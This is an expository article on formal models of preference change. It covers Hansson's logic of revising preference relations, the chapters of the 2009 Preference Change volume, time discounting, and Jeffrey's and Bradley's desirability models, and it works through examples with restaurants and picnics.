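# Formal models of preference change: Hansson's logic and the Grüne-Yanoff and Hansson volume

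## What preference change is and how to tell its kinds apart

A preference is a person's comparative evaluation. Someone who prefers tea to coffee ranks tea above coffee, whether or not tea is better in some impersonal sense. Preference change occurs when a person comes to rank things differently, as when adults lose their taste for childhood games or a shopper tires of a brand. Philosophers and economists use preferences to explain what people do and to assess whether they act rationally, and both uses become difficult if the preferences change in the meantime.

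In 1995 the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson published a logic of preference change, a formal account of how a person can take on a new preference, or drop an old one, and still hold preferences that fit together. In 2009 he and another philosopher, Till Grüne-Yanoff, edited *Preference Change*, a volume of twelve chapters from philosophy, economics and psychology. They complained that preference change is "often invoked but rarely properly accounted for". Social scientists had repeatedly faced the possibility that what they were explaining, or some factor they had left out, was altering their subjects' preferences. A few had tried to study this systematically, without lasting effect, and the editors thought the subject had advanced little since the middle of the twentieth century. They wanted very simple formal models, each of one possible mechanism, rather than a complete theory. These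 models might later become part of larger theories that fit the evidence. Such a model can show that a mechanism is coherent and what follows from it, but not whether people's preferences actually change that way.

### Preferences as sets of pairs

Grüne-Yanoff (2011), in *Preference change and conservatism*, described a diner who prefers an Afghan restaurant to a Bangladeshi one, and the Bangladeshi one to a Chinese one. These preferences are strict, meaning that she finds the first restaurant in each pair better than the second (in symbols, Afghan ≻ Bangladeshi). If she found two restaurants equally good, she would be indifferent between them. She weakly prefers X to Y (X ≽ Y) when she finds X at least as good as Y, which covers both strict preference and indifference. Logicians like to start from weak preference because they can use it to define the other two. Strict preference is X ≽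 Y without Y ≽ X, and indifference is X ≽ Y together with Y ≽ X.

A preference relation is a set of ordered pairs. The diner's strict relation contains (Afghan, Bangladeshi), (Bangladeshi, Chinese) and (Afghan, Chinese). The last pair follows from the first two by transitivity, the rule that if X is at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z. A second common requirement is completeness, which means that for any two alternatives, she weakly prefers at least one to the other. Her preferences would be incomplete if she had never formed a view on how Bangladeshi food compares with Chinese.

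Hansson and Grüne-Yanoff's *Preferences* (2006), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discusses how far real people's preferences should be expected to be complete and transitive. Completeness is often unnecessary, since someone who knows her favourite among five objects has no need to rank the other four. It may also be unattainable, as when a person has to compare the destruction of the pyramids at Giza with the extinction of the giant panda. Transitivity has counterexamples too. In one, each of 1,000 cups of coffee contains one more grain of sugar than the one before. A drinker cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so she is indifferent between them, yet she clearly prefers the first cup to the last.

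The best-known defence of transitivity is the money pump. A stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A. She owns A and pays a dealer 10 cents to swap it for C, another 10 cents to swap C for B, and another 10 cents to swap B for A. She now has the stamp she started with, is 30 cents poorer, and is ready to make the same trades again. The argument assumes that she will always pay something for the next swap, whatever has happened so far, but a collector who noticed the pattern might stop. Still, most formal work on preference change requires the changed preferences to be transitive.

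### What the twelve chapters model

The editors wrote two of the chapters, an introduction to the field and one that adapts the logic of changing beliefs to preferences. Johan van Benthem, in *For better or for worse*, reports on the recent growth of logics in which an event, such as a command or a suggestion, reorders a person's ranking of possible situations. Dick de Jongh and Fenrong Liu derive preferences from a ranked list of desirable properties and beliefs about which objects have them, so a change in either can change the preference. Richard Bradley assigns each proposition a number for how much the person wants it to be true, and works out how changing one number affects the others. Wolfgang Spohn, in *Why the Received Models of Considering Preference Change Must Fail* (2009), argues that the usual decision trees leave out information that a sound decision rule needs. Wlodek Rabinowicz,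 in *Preference Utilitarianism by Way of Preference Change?* (2009), examines a gap in R. M. Hare's argument that morality consists in satisfying people's preferences. Luc Bovens writes on the ethics of nudges, small changes in how a choice is presented that steer people without forbidding anything.

The remaining four chapters deal with mechanisms that most readers will recognise. Brian Hill's *Three analyses of sour grapes* is about the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. Preferences that adapt to what a person can get are a problem for anyone who measures welfare by satisfied preferences. By that measure, the fox loses nothing when someone fences off the vine, even though being kept from the grapes caused his distaste. Hill compares three models of the phenomenon and uses them to examine how decisions taken in different situations relate to one another. He thought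 the theories of preference change available at the time gave no firm understanding of it. It is not even obvious whether the fox's beliefs or his desires have changed. Taken literally, he has a new belief about how ripe the grapes are, but the usual moral of the fable is that he has talked himself out of wanting them.

Edward McClennen's chapter concerns preference changes that other people can exploit. The stamp collector's preferences formed a cycle at a single moment, but a dealer can also profit from someone whose preferences are transitive at every moment, if they reverse on a schedule. Suppose she prefers A to B every morning and B to A every evening, and pays 10 cents for each swap. The dealer makes 20 cents a day. Transitivity does not protect her because the conflict is between her preferences at different times. She would need to foresee the reversal and plan around it. McClennen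 had long defended one way of doing so, which he called resolute choice. The person settles on a plan and keeps to it even when a later preference favours dropping it.

George Ainslie models self-control as people predicting their own later choices, which makes sense only with an account of how people value delayed rewards. Werner Güth, Hartmut Kliemt and Stefan Napel instead study a population in which some members would exploit a partner who trusted them and others have an inner aversion to doing so. Everyone chooses rationally by their own preferences, and the material success of those choices determines which preferences spread. Economists call this the indirect evolutionary approach. The mix of preferences in the population can change even if no individual's preferences do. The three add that how hard it is to tell the two types apart depends on how common each type is. If one type is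 rare, people talk about its members, so they are easy to spot. If both are common, detection is harder and may not be worth the effort. The proportion of trustworthy people therefore affects how much a person benefits from being trustworthy, which in turn changes the proportion.

### Time, belief or evaluation

Hansson and Grüne-Yanoff's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry sorts models that explain preference change into three groups. One can tell which kind of change has occurred by comparing the person before and after. If the only difference is how far off the rewards are, it is a case of time preference. If she has a new belief, and the new preference follows from that belief together with what she already valued, the change is doxastic (from the Greek for belief). If her basic evaluations are different, the change is valuational.

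Time first. Most people would rather have a large sum of money now than in five years. Paul Samuelson's model of 1937, still the standard one in economics, treats the present value of a future good as the product of two factors, the value of having it at once and a discount for the delay:

v(A, t) = v(A, t₀) / (1 + r)^(t − t₀)

Here r is the discount rate and t − t₀ is the length of the delay. In this model, called exponential discounting, each extra day divides the value by the same factor, 1 + r. A person may today prefer one apple now to two tomorrow, and also prefer two apples in 51 days to one in 50. Her first preference requires 1 > 2/(1 + r), so r must be greater than 1 per day. But the extra fifty days divide both values in the later comparison by the same factor, so the same r would make her prefer the one apple there too. No value of r yields this ordinary pair of preferences.

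Hyperbolic discounting does yield both. In its simplest form, it divides a reward's value by 1 + kD, where D is the delay and k measures impatience. If k is 1.5 per day, one apple now is worth 1 and two tomorrow are worth 2/2.5, or 0.8, so she takes the one. One apple in 50 days is worth 1/76, about 0.013, and two in 51 days are worth 2/77.5, about 0.026, so she prefers to wait for the two. But her preference switches about eight hours before the single apple is due, even though she has learned nothing new and the value of an immediate apple hasn't changed.

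Ainslie did much to establish the hyperbolic curve in psychology, and his account of self-control builds on it. Suppose the apple choice recurs every two days, and she treats today's decision as a forecast of her next three. Taking the single apple on all four occasions is now worth 1.49 in total, and waiting on all four is worth 1.57. So she waits, even though her curve is the same one that made her take the single apple when she considered that choice alone. Her self-control can fail just as easily, because one lapse makes her doubt that she will wait next time, and that doubt removes her reason for waiting now.

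Neither curve accounts for all the patterns in how people value future outcomes. People discount gains more steeply than losses, and small amounts more steeply than large ones. They also apply different rates to money and health, and many would like their standard of living to rise over a working life rather than fall. A model that applies a single discount to all goods cannot account for these patterns, and the editors leave open whether "time preference" describes anything real.

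Beliefs act on preferences in two ways. A person who thinks that fluoride prevents cavities prefers fluoride toothpaste, and may stop preferring it if she stops believing that. In this case one thing makes another more likely. But a belief can also matter without any such connection: how much someone wants to win a trip to Florida depends on the weather she expects there, although winning does nothing to the weather. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey published a model in 1977 that covers both. It starts from possible worlds, complete ways things might turn out, and gives each a fixed value. The value of a proposition X, written U(X), is the average value of the worlds in which X is true, weighted by their probability. When the person becomes certain of a proposition A, the new value of X is

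U_A(X) = U(A ∩ X)

that is, the old value of A and X being true together.

Suppose an agent values a trip at 10 in sunshine and −5 in a storm, and values staying home at 3 in any weather. The chance of sun is 0.8 whether or not she goes. The trip's expected value is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−5) = 7, so she prefers to go. Then she learns that a storm is certain. The trip is now worth −5, the value she already gave to "trip and storm", while staying home is still worth 3. Her preference has reversed, although the value she gives each outcome has not changed.

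The model assumes that the values of the worlds never change, and it covers only beliefs that become certain. The second restriction is easy to relax by using more general rules for updating probabilities. If the chance of sun is p, the trip is worth 15p − 5, so she stays home once p drops below 8/15, or about 53 per cent. A gloomy forecast can therefore change her preference without making her certain about the weather. Dropping the first restriction would mean giving up the idea that all preference change comes from changes in belief.

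Suppose instead that the forecast stays good, but she has stopped liking hot weather, so the value of a sunny trip has dropped from 10 to 2. The trip as a whole is now worth 0.6, and she again stays home. Someone who saw only the cancelled booking could not tell the two cases apart. Asking whether she would go if sunshine were certain would distinguish them. She would go in the first case, because a sunny trip is worth 10 to her and staying home is worth 3, but not in the second, where a sunny trip is worth only 2.

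### Are tastes ever what changes?

A well-known position in economics holds that behaviour can always be explained without a change in preferences. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, proposed that tastes neither change capriciously nor differ importantly between people. They compared tastes to the Rocky Mountains and saw no point in disputing either, because both will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. On their view, an economist who explains some behaviour by a change in taste should have kept looking for a difference in prices or incomes. They admitted that they could not prove this directly, and the test was whether economists who worked this way would explain more than those who did not.

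Stigler and Becker's method assumes that a household buys market goods only to produce the things it really wants, using its own time and skill as well. Each of these things has a "shadow price", the cost to that household of producing a little more of it. Alfred Marshall had observed that the more good music people hear, the stronger their taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker replied that listening builds up a skill, which they called consumption capital, so that an hour of music yields more appreciation than it used to. This lowers the shadow price of appreciation, and people consume more of it with the same tastes as before.

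Heroin works in the opposite direction. The user wants euphoria, but each use reduces the capacity for later euphoria, so its price goes up. Suppose a dose yields 10 units of euphoria at first and only 4 later. A user who cuts back from 10 units to 8 now needs two doses instead of one, so heroin use doubles even though the user gets less euphoria. From this Stigler and Becker concluded that a demand that responds little to price causes addiction rather than resulting from it. They also predicted that taxes would do little to reduce an addict's use of a harmful drug.

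This approach is ingenious, and it should be tried before a puzzling choice is put down to a change in taste. The editors nevertheless think that tastes do change, for several reasons. Models of habit, imitation and parental influence have explained behaviour successfully by assuming such changes. Feeding and sexual behaviour vary with blood sugar and hormones. People remember wanting different things, and ideas such as refining one's taste make little sense if tastes are constant. A follower of Stigler and Becker could redescribe most of this without assuming that tastes change, for instance by treating a hormone as an input into household production. The editors' other argument is harder to answer. Explanations by prices and incomes are much like explanations by changed information, and models of belief-driven preference change obey strict constraints. Jeffrey's model, for example, keeps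 the values of worlds fixed. There is little reason to expect every change in preference to satisfy such constraints.

Bradley (2008), in *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*, set out three models of increasing scope. In the narrowest, only a person's information changes. The next also allows her prior beliefs to change, and the widest also allows changes in her fundamental desires. Fixed tastes are then a special case of a more general model, so economists have to argue for the restriction instead of assuming it. The restriction also does not always make explanations simpler, because holding tastes constant may require assuming hidden changes in belief for which there is no more evidence than for a change in taste.

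Dietrich and List (2009), in *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change*, began from cases where learning seems the wrong explanation. A businessman survives a plane crash and devotes his life to charity. A man with racist preferences becomes close to a new neighbour of another race and gives them up. Both have learned something, no doubt, but it is hard to name the fact that would have produced the same change if they had read it in a newspaper. In Dietrich and List's model every alternative has a position on a number of dimensions, and only some of these, the set S, are "motivationally salient" for the person, meaning that they play a part in shaping her preferences. The utility of an alternative x is the sum of its values on those dimensions alone:

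u_S(x) = Σ v_j(x_j), summed over the dimensions j in S

In their example, a large car scores 8 for convenience and 2 for energy efficiency, and a small car scores 5 and 9. A buyer who cares only about convenience prefers the large car. Once she also cares about efficiency, she prefers the small car, whose scores add up to 14 against the large car's 10. Buyers had always known that large cars use a lot of fuel, so the change need not come from learning a new fact.

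Dimensions can also stop mattering. A poor person who becomes rich may stop caring how a policy affects poverty while still knowing everything she knew about it. Bayesian learning cannot naturally represent this because it only adds information. One can keep preferences fixed by describing the alternatives in ever finer detail, but Dietrich and List object that this attributes an unnaturally complicated set of possibilities to people. A defender of stable tastes might answer that the functions v_j in Dietrich and List's equation never change, and that these are the real tastes. That is a fair reading of the model, but the buyer's choice still changes without a change in price or income, and possibly without new information, whereas Stigler and Becker said the explanation would always lie in one of these.

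If basic evaluations do sometimes change, the theory has a gap. Jeffrey's formula determines what a person should prefer after learning a fact, but she has no comparable rule for when she simply comes to like something better. Grüne-Yanoff's diner, for example, has recently sampled the Chinese and Afghan menus and now prefers Chinese food to Afghan. She cannot reverse that one pair and leave the others alone, because she would then prefer Afghan to Bangladeshi, Bangladeshi to Chinese, and Chinese to Afghan, which is the stamp collector's cycle. Even if she allows no ties, three rankings agree with her new preference: Chinese, Afghan, Bangladeshi; Chinese, Bangladeshi, Afghan; or Bangladeshi, Chinese, Afghan. Her visits to the two restaurants do not determine which she should adopt. Hansson built his logic to work out what must happen to a person's other preferences when one has changed.

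## How to revise a set of preferences with Hansson's model

Hansson adapted his method from work on beliefs. In 1985 Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published the AGM theory of belief revision, named after their initials. It describes how a person can add or remove a belief while staying consistent and changing as little else as possible. Suppose someone believes that the museum opens every weekday and that today is Tuesday, and then finds it closed. She has to give up either her belief about the opening hours or her belief about the date, and consistency alone does not determine which. The diner who comes to prefer Chinese food to Afghan has the same kind of problem.

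In *The Structure of Values and Norms* (2001), which reworks the 1995 paper, Hansson called models of this type input-assimilating. Such a model takes a state and an input and returns a new state, without explicitly representing time. He thought these models extremely well suited to databases, which change only when someone changes them, and tolerably well suited to human minds. People's values also change without any immediate outside cause, but he was willing to ignore those changes to study the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains that he also distinguished forming a preference from the adjustments that follow it. His model covers only the adjustments, so it applies once the diner has her new preference.

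### Writing the preferences down

The procedure begins with the diner's old strict preferences as a set of pairs. With A for the Afghan restaurant, B for the Bangladeshi and C for the Chinese, the set is

R = {(A, B), (B, C), (A, C)}

She also needs rules that any new set must obey, here transitivity and a ban on strictly preferring each of two restaurants to the other. Hansson did not insist on completeness. He thought the benefit of comparing more alternatives may not justify the effort, according to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his book *The Structure of Values and Norms*.

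A single relation, or set of pairs, cannot describe someone who is partly undecided. Suppose a wine drinker has concluded that either Dolcetto (D) or Lambrusco (L) is better than her usual Nebbiolo (N), but has not decided which. In a single relation, "D is better than N, or L is better than N" is true only if the relation contains (D, N) or (L, N), and either pair would mean she had decided. Hansson therefore used a set of relations, which he called a preference model. As Grüne-Yanoff sets it out, a statement holds in the model only if every relation in the set makes it true. The drinker's model has one relation that contains (D, N) but not (L, N), and another that contains (L, N) but not (D, N). The "or" statement is true in both relations, so it holds. Each half of the statement is false in one of them, so neither half holds.

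Preference models also distinguish two reasons for not ranking a pair of alternatives. If someone thinks that the loss of the pyramids and the loss of the giant panda cannot be compared, their model contains a single relation, which includes neither ordered pair of the two losses. If they are sure that one loss would be worse but have not decided which, their model contains two relations, one for each answer.

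### Four kinds of change

Hansson defined four operations and proved that they satisfy postulates, general conditions that a rational change of each kind should meet.

In revision, the person comes to hold a statement, as the diner does with "C is better than A". The new model must make the statement true, satisfy the rules, and be as close as possible to the old one. If she already held the statement, nothing changes, because no model is closer to the old one than the old one. If she was undecided, she only has to discard the relations that make the statement false. For example, the wine drinker who settles on Dolcetto keeps one of her two relations and drops the other.

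In contraction, the diner stops holding a statement without adopting its opposite. She might no longer think Afghan food better than Chinese, yet not prefer Chinese either. Hansson defined contraction through revision, since to give up a statement is to become open to its being false. The diner keeps her old relation and adds the closest relations in which the statement is false, so contraction never gives her a new preference. If she allows gaps in her ranking, the closest relations without (A, C) are {(A, B)} and {(B, C)}, because keeping both pairs would bring (A, C) back by transitivity. Her model now has three relations. No single comparison is true in all of them, but she still holds that A is better than B or B is better than C.

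If she later goes back to preferring Afghan food to Chinese, she recovers her whole original ranking, because the original relation is still in the set. Logicians call this property recovery, and it is the most doubtful of the postulates. Someone who stops preferring Afghan to Chinese may also lose her preference for Bangladeshi over Chinese. She may then regain the first preference without the second, which Hansson's contraction does not allow.

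Subtraction removes an alternative. If the Bangladeshi restaurant closes, the diner deletes every pair that includes B and is left with (A, C). This cannot break transitivity, which already held for every three restaurants on the old list. Addition brings in a new alternative, such as an Ethiopian restaurant. The simplest model keeps the old comparisons and allows the new restaurant any position. A strict ranking of three restaurants has four such positions, so her model contains four relations until she chooses among them. Adding a restaurant and then subtracting it restores her original preferences, but subtracting one and then adding it again does not, because the subtraction deleted the record of where it ranked.

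### Counting the changed pairs

Revision requires a measure of closeness. For a finite set of alternatives, Hansson's distance between two relations is the number of pairs that belong to one but not the other:

d(R, R′) = |(R \ R′) ∪ (R′ \ R)|

Reversing one comparison adds 2 to the distance, because it removes one pair from the relation and adds another. Grüne-Yanoff applies this to the three rankings without ties that agree with the diner's new preference.

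| New ranking | Comparisons reversed | Distance | Changes between A and B | Changes between B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, C, A | A–C, A–B | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| C, A, B | A–C, B–C | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| C, B, A | all three | 6 | 2 | 2 |

Counting rules out C-B-A, which reverses every preference she had. This applies conservatism, the principle that a change should alter no more preferences than it must. B-C-A and C-A-B remain tied. If she allows gaps, a third result ties with them at distance 4, in which she holds only "C is better than A" and has no view on how the Bangladeshi restaurant compares with either of the others. The tie arises because dropping a comparison adds half as much distance as reversing one.

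Longer lists produce more ties. Suppose someone has a complete ranking of the 23 dishes on a lunch menu and comes to prefer the bottom dish to the top one. Putting the bottom dish above the top one takes one reversal. Each of the other 21 dishes adds one more if it ends up above both or below both, and two if it ends up between them. The way to make the fewest reversals is to keep those 21 in their old order and split them at some point, with the dishes before the split above the pair and the rest below it. The split can go in 22 places, so 22 rankings tie, each with 22 reversals.

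Hansson's revision can leave a tie unbroken, because it returns a preference model, which may contain several relations. The diner's new model contains both B-C-A and C-A-B. In this model, C is better than A, and the Bangladeshi restaurant is either better than both the others or worse than both. She is undecided only about which. Haret and Wallner (2022), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Revising Preferences*, found the same tie with a streaming service that has ranked an arthouse film above a biopic and the biopic above a comedy. The user then reports liking the comedy better than the arthouse film. Three rankings fit this report, and Haret and Wallner count how many reversals each requires, which gives 2, 2 and 3. They show that no single preference statement in their language captures exactly the two tied rankings. One of their operators therefore returns a set of statements, but a service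 that has to display its films in a line needs one ranking.

### Loosening some alternatives first

Hansson breaks ties with a priority index, a set of alternatives that the person is more willing to move in her ranking. She first counts only the changed pairs with neither member in the index, and keeps the rankings with the lowest count. If several remain, she counts all the changed pairs.

If the diner loosens only C, she first looks for a ranking that keeps her preference for A over B. Of the three rankings, only C-A-B does, so she adopts it. If she loosens only A, she first looks for one that keeps her preference for B over C, and she adopts B-C-A. In each case she moves the loosened restaurant and leaves the other two in their old order.

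Grüne-Yanoff gives two conflicting descriptions of the index. In one sentence, he describes it as the set of preferences that should change last. In another, he gives priority to keeping preferences between alternatives outside the index, so preferences about the alternatives inside it change first. The second description agrees with the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, which Hansson co-wrote. In that entry, the input may specify which alternatives move while the others keep their previous positions.

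With three restaurants there are eight possible indexes, and only {A} and {C} break the tie. The diner has just sampled the menus at A and C, so it would be natural to loosen both, but that leaves B-C-A and C-A-B tied. If her experience gives her no reason to move one restaurant rather than the other, it seems right that the logic should leave them tied.

No index selects C-B-A, which Grüne-Yanoff regards as a possible weakness. Suppose the Afghan and Bangladeshi restaurants both have Pakistani chefs and serve similar food. Coming to prefer Chinese food to one of them might then be a reason to prefer it to the other. He concedes that the index cannot express a conditional rule, such as that a change in the preference between A and B must also change the preference between B and C. That is a real limit, but the example does not quite establish a need for C-B-A, because C-A-B also places Chinese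 food above both the others, with one fewer reversal. If the diner does want C-B-A, she can revise by the fuller input "C is better than B, and B is better than A".

Haret and Wallner break ties by ranking comparisons instead of naming alternatives. The user's old comparisons between neighbouring films are "arthouse over biopic" and "biopic over comedy", and the service ranks these by how reluctantly the user would give them up. It starts from the new preference and restores the old comparisons in that order, skipping any that would create a cycle. If "arthouse over biopic" comes first, the result is comedy, arthouse film, biopic. This method always produces a single ranking, but someone has to supply a ranking of the user's preferences as well as a ranking of the films.

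### Where preferences differ from beliefs

Grüne-Yanoff and Hansson returned to the analogy with belief in their own chapter of the 2009 volume. They concluded that the general framework of states and inputs also applies to preferences, but that several parts of it need to be modified.

One modification concerns the input. When someone learns that the museum is closed, a sentence can express both what she has learned and why her other beliefs must change. But a preference may change because of something that isn't a sentence, such as a bad meal, a hormone or pressure from friends. Grüne-Yanoff and Hansson therefore distinguished primary inputs, which are non-linguistic, from secondary inputs, which are linguistic. The diner's miserable evening at the Afghan restaurant would be a primary input, and "C is better than A" the secondary input that represents its effect. Explaining how the evening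 produced the preference is a task for psychology. Some influences may have no suitable secondary input. For example, if friends persuade the diner that her tastes need not form a ranking, she gives up the rule of transitivity rather than a particular preference.

The input must include the priority information. In belief revision, theorists often assume that a person would already give up some beliefs more readily than others, and that this ordering determines which ones she drops. For preferences, the right adjustment may depend on what has just happened. A wonderful meal at the Chinese restaurant is a reason to move C up and leave the rest alone, which gives C-A-B. A terrible one at the Afghan restaurant is a reason to move A down, which gives B-C-A. In both cases the new preference is "C is better than A", so that sentence alone does not determine which ranking should result.

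They also advised more caution about representing preferences as sentences than is usual for beliefs. Someone can prefer one smell to another without ever having put it into words. Applying logic to preferences that are easy to state can also give odd results, as in an example from Hansson's 2001 book. A person prefers receiving 100 tomorrow to receiving 50. "I receive 100" is logically equivalent to "I receive 100 and someone robs me the day after, or I receive 100 and nobody robs me". If equivalent sentences can replace each other, she must also prefer this longer prospect to receiving 50. That sounds wrong in ordinary language, because mentioning the robbery suggests that she would choose 100 even if she were certain to lose it. Hansson kept the replacement rule anyway, because the logic would lose much of its simplicity and strength without it.

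### How hard the calculation is

A computer that stores someone's preferences has to carry out these operations quickly. Mindolin and Chomicki (2009), in *Contracting preference relations for database applications*, give the example of Mary, who prefers newer cars and, among cars from the same year, cheaper ones. Her search returns only a 2007 Kia for 12,000. She finds this too narrow and decides that a 2007 car for 12,000 is not better than one for 15,000. Deleting that comparison alone would break transitivity, because she would still prefer 12,000 to 14,000 and 14,000 to 15,000. One repair is to drop her preference for a 12,000 car over any other 2007 car costing up to 15,000. Her search then also returns a Volkswagen for 15,000.

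Other repairs would also be minimal, meaning that no smaller part of any of them would be enough. Mindolin and Chomicki suggest showing Mary the result and letting her protect any preferences she wants to keep before trying again. The cautious alternative is to drop every comparison that appears in any minimal repair, but this can be drastic. If someone with a strict ranking of four things gives up only her preference for the top one over the bottom one, this method deletes all six of her comparisons.

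In *Efficient minimal preference change*, Alechina, Liu and Logan looked for the contraction that deletes the fewest comparisons. Their example is Alice, who ranks apples above pears, pears above oranges and oranges above bananas. She then learns about the health benefits of bananas and comes to prefer them to apples. She has to delete "apples over bananas" and break the chains from apples to bananas through pears and through oranges. She can break the chains by deleting either her preferences for apples over pears and oranges or her preferences for pears and oranges over bananas. Either way she deletes three comparisons in total, one more than the number of fruits in between. A program only has to find the fruits in between and delete one comparison for each, so its running time grows in proportion to the number of alternatives.

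Alechina and her co-authors then define revision as contraction followed by adding the new preference, whereas Hansson derived contraction from revision. Once Alice adds "bananas over apples" and applies transitivity, her ranking from best to worst is either pears, oranges, bananas, apples (apples moved to the bottom) or bananas, apples, pears, oranges (bananas moved to the top). The diner likewise could move A down or C up.

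Giving up several preferences at once is much harder. Suppose the diner wants to drop both "A is better than C" and "A is better than B". If she starts with the first, she must also break the chain through B, and may do so by deleting "B is better than C". She then deletes "A is better than B", making three deletions in all. Had she considered both together, she could have deleted only the two she wanted to drop. The number of combinations to consider can grow exponentially with the number of preferences to drop. Alechina and colleagues proved that finding the smallest deletion for a set of preferences is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Their proof uses a problem already known to be hard, that of cutting the fewest links in a network to disconnect certain pairs of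 points. They also found a fast algorithm for sets in which removing one preference does not interfere with removing another.

The fast results depend on a simpler logic than Hansson's. In it, someone who finds ice cream and sorbet equally good, and prefers fruit salad to ice cream, need not prefer fruit salad to sorbet. Alechina and her two co-authors left out the rule that would require this because they had no efficient algorithm that included it, and because a person might compare ice cream with sorbet by taste but with fruit salad by health. Their logic also has no "or", so it cannot express the wine drinker's view that Dolcetto or Lambrusco is better than Nebbiolo. Hansson's operations allow such statements, but the three judged those operations clearly much harder to compute.

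## How to choose between Hansson's model and its rivals

Hansson's model records which restaurant the diner prefers, but not by how much or how likely she is to end up there. Richard Bradley's Bayesian model, the subject of his chapter "Preference Kinematics" in the 2009 volume, includes both. It describes a person by a probability function p, which gives her degree of belief in each proposition, and a desirability function v, which gives how much she wants each one to be true. Jeffrey had used the word "kinematics" for his rule on how a change in some probabilities should affect the rest, and Bradley wanted a similar rule for desirabilities. In *The kinematics of belief and desire* (2007), he treated preference change as a matter of judgement, in which people make up their minds, and not as the automatic result of adding information to fixed desires.

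### How one change of taste spreads

Bradley's rule starts from a partition, a list of propositions A₁, A₂ and so on, exactly one of which is true. If the person's tastes change but her beliefs do not, the new desirability of any proposition X is

v*(X) = v(X) + Σ (v*(Aᵢ) − v(Aᵢ)) · p(Aᵢ|X)

where v* is desirability after the change and p(Aᵢ|X) is the probability of Aᵢ if X is true. Suppose someone comes to find rain 10 points more desirable, while dry weather keeps its old value. If a picnic carries a 0.3 chance of rain, it gains 10 × 0.3 = 3 points. The connection need not be causal. If a wet pavement makes it 90 per cent likely that it has rained, "the pavement is wet" gains 9 points, although hosing down the pavement would not bring rain.

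A fuller version of the rule allows beliefs to change at the same time. Suppose a dry picnic is worth 20, a rainy one is worth −10, and the chance of rain is 0.3. The picnic is then worth 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × (−10) = 11. After the change of taste, a rainy picnic is worth 0 and the picnic as a whole is worth 14. If a new forecast then raises the chance of rain to 0.6, the picnic's value falls to 8. Hansson's logic cannot reproduce this calculation because it contains no probabilities.

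The rule assumes that her preferences within each kind of weather stay the same. If she preferred a rainy cinema trip to a rainy picnic, she still does, because both gain 10 points. This assumption fails for someone who has come to enjoy getting wet outdoors but still gets nothing from rain in a cinema. She needs a finer partition that separates rainy picnics from other rainy days. Grüne-Yanoff notes that Bradley showed that, for any change, some partition will work. But the finer the partition, the more new values she has to supply before she can apply the rule.

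### Where the third restaurant goes

The diner who comes to prefer Chinese food to Afghan has to supply all the new values herself. Her partition consists of the Afghan (A), Bangladeshi (B) and Chinese (C) restaurants. She cannot eat at two of them at once, so p(A|B) and p(C|B) are both zero, and Bradley's rule for the Bangladeshi restaurant reduces to v*(B) = v*(B). This identity does not determine whether B belongs above the other two, below them or in between.

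Hansson's count of changed pairs gives distances of 4 for B-C-A, 4 for C-A-B and 6 for C-B-A, so it at least rules out C-B-A. Bradley's model has no measure of closeness, so Grüne-Yanoff proposed two when he compared the models. The first counts how many restaurants need a new desirability. B-C-A needs a new number only for A, C-A-B only for C, and C-B-A for both A and C. The distances are therefore 1, 1 and 2, the same order as Hansson's count. The second measure, which Bradley suggested to him, adds up how far the desirabilities move. If A, B and C start at 3, 2 and 1, and the diner spaces them evenly again afterwards, the values move by a total of 4 points for each ranking. Dividing by the average value, 2, and by the number of restaurants, 3, gives 2/3 for all three rankings. This measure therefore treats reversing every preference as the same size of change as reversing two of them.

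With a fourth restaurant, D, at the bottom of the old ranking, twelve rankings put C above A. These four show how the measures diverge:

| New ranking | Changed pairs | Reassigned desirabilities | Summed differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, A, B, D | 4 | 1 | 2/5 |
| B, C, A, D | 4 | 1 | 2/5 |
| B, C, D, A | 6 | 1 | 3/5 |
| C, B, A, D | 6 | 2 | 2/5 |

Moving A to the bottom requires only one new desirability but reverses three preferences. Swapping A and C also reverses three preferences, but the desirabilities move no further than in the two closest rankings. Each Bayesian measure therefore allows a result that pair counting rules out, and the only results that both Bayesian measures allow are the two that pair counting selects. Grüne-Yanoff concludes that pair counting is right, because the effort of a revision depends on how many judgements the person has to change. This assumes that people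 store preferences as judgements about pairs, so the right measure depends partly on psychology. He allows that counting new desirabilities would be more plausible if people store a rating for each alternative. For example, someone who gives restaurants marks out of ten has to change only one mark to move restaurant A to the bottom.

The models also differ in whether they allow gaps in a person's preferences. Suppose two diners both prefer A to B and B to C, but only one of them has compared A with C, and she prefers A. Both then come to prefer C to B, without changing any other preference, and later B to A. The diner with the full ranking, now A-C-B, has to choose between B-A-C and C-B-A, which are equally close to it. The other diner can just reverse her preference between A and B, because she has no preference between A and C that would conflict with the change. Grüne-Yanoff thinks this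 is the right result. Bradley's model uses numbers that make every pair comparable, so it cannot distinguish the two diners. But the example works only if the second diner's preferences need not be transitive, since transitivity would have required her to prefer A to C from the start. It is therefore no objection to Bradley's model for anyone who thinks rational preferences must be transitive.

Bradley later allowed for other gaps. He represented an undecided person by a set of "avatars", each with its own probabilities and desirabilities. Each avatar is one way she might make up her mind completely, and she prefers X to Y only if every avatar does. The wine drinker who thinks that either Dolcetto or Lambrusco is better than Nebbiolo, but hasn't decided which, would have some avatars that prefer Dolcetto to Nebbiolo and others that prefer Lambrusco to Nebbiolo. She would lose some of them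 when she decided. This is close to Hansson's preference model, except that an avatar's probabilities and desirabilities always produce a complete and transitive ranking.

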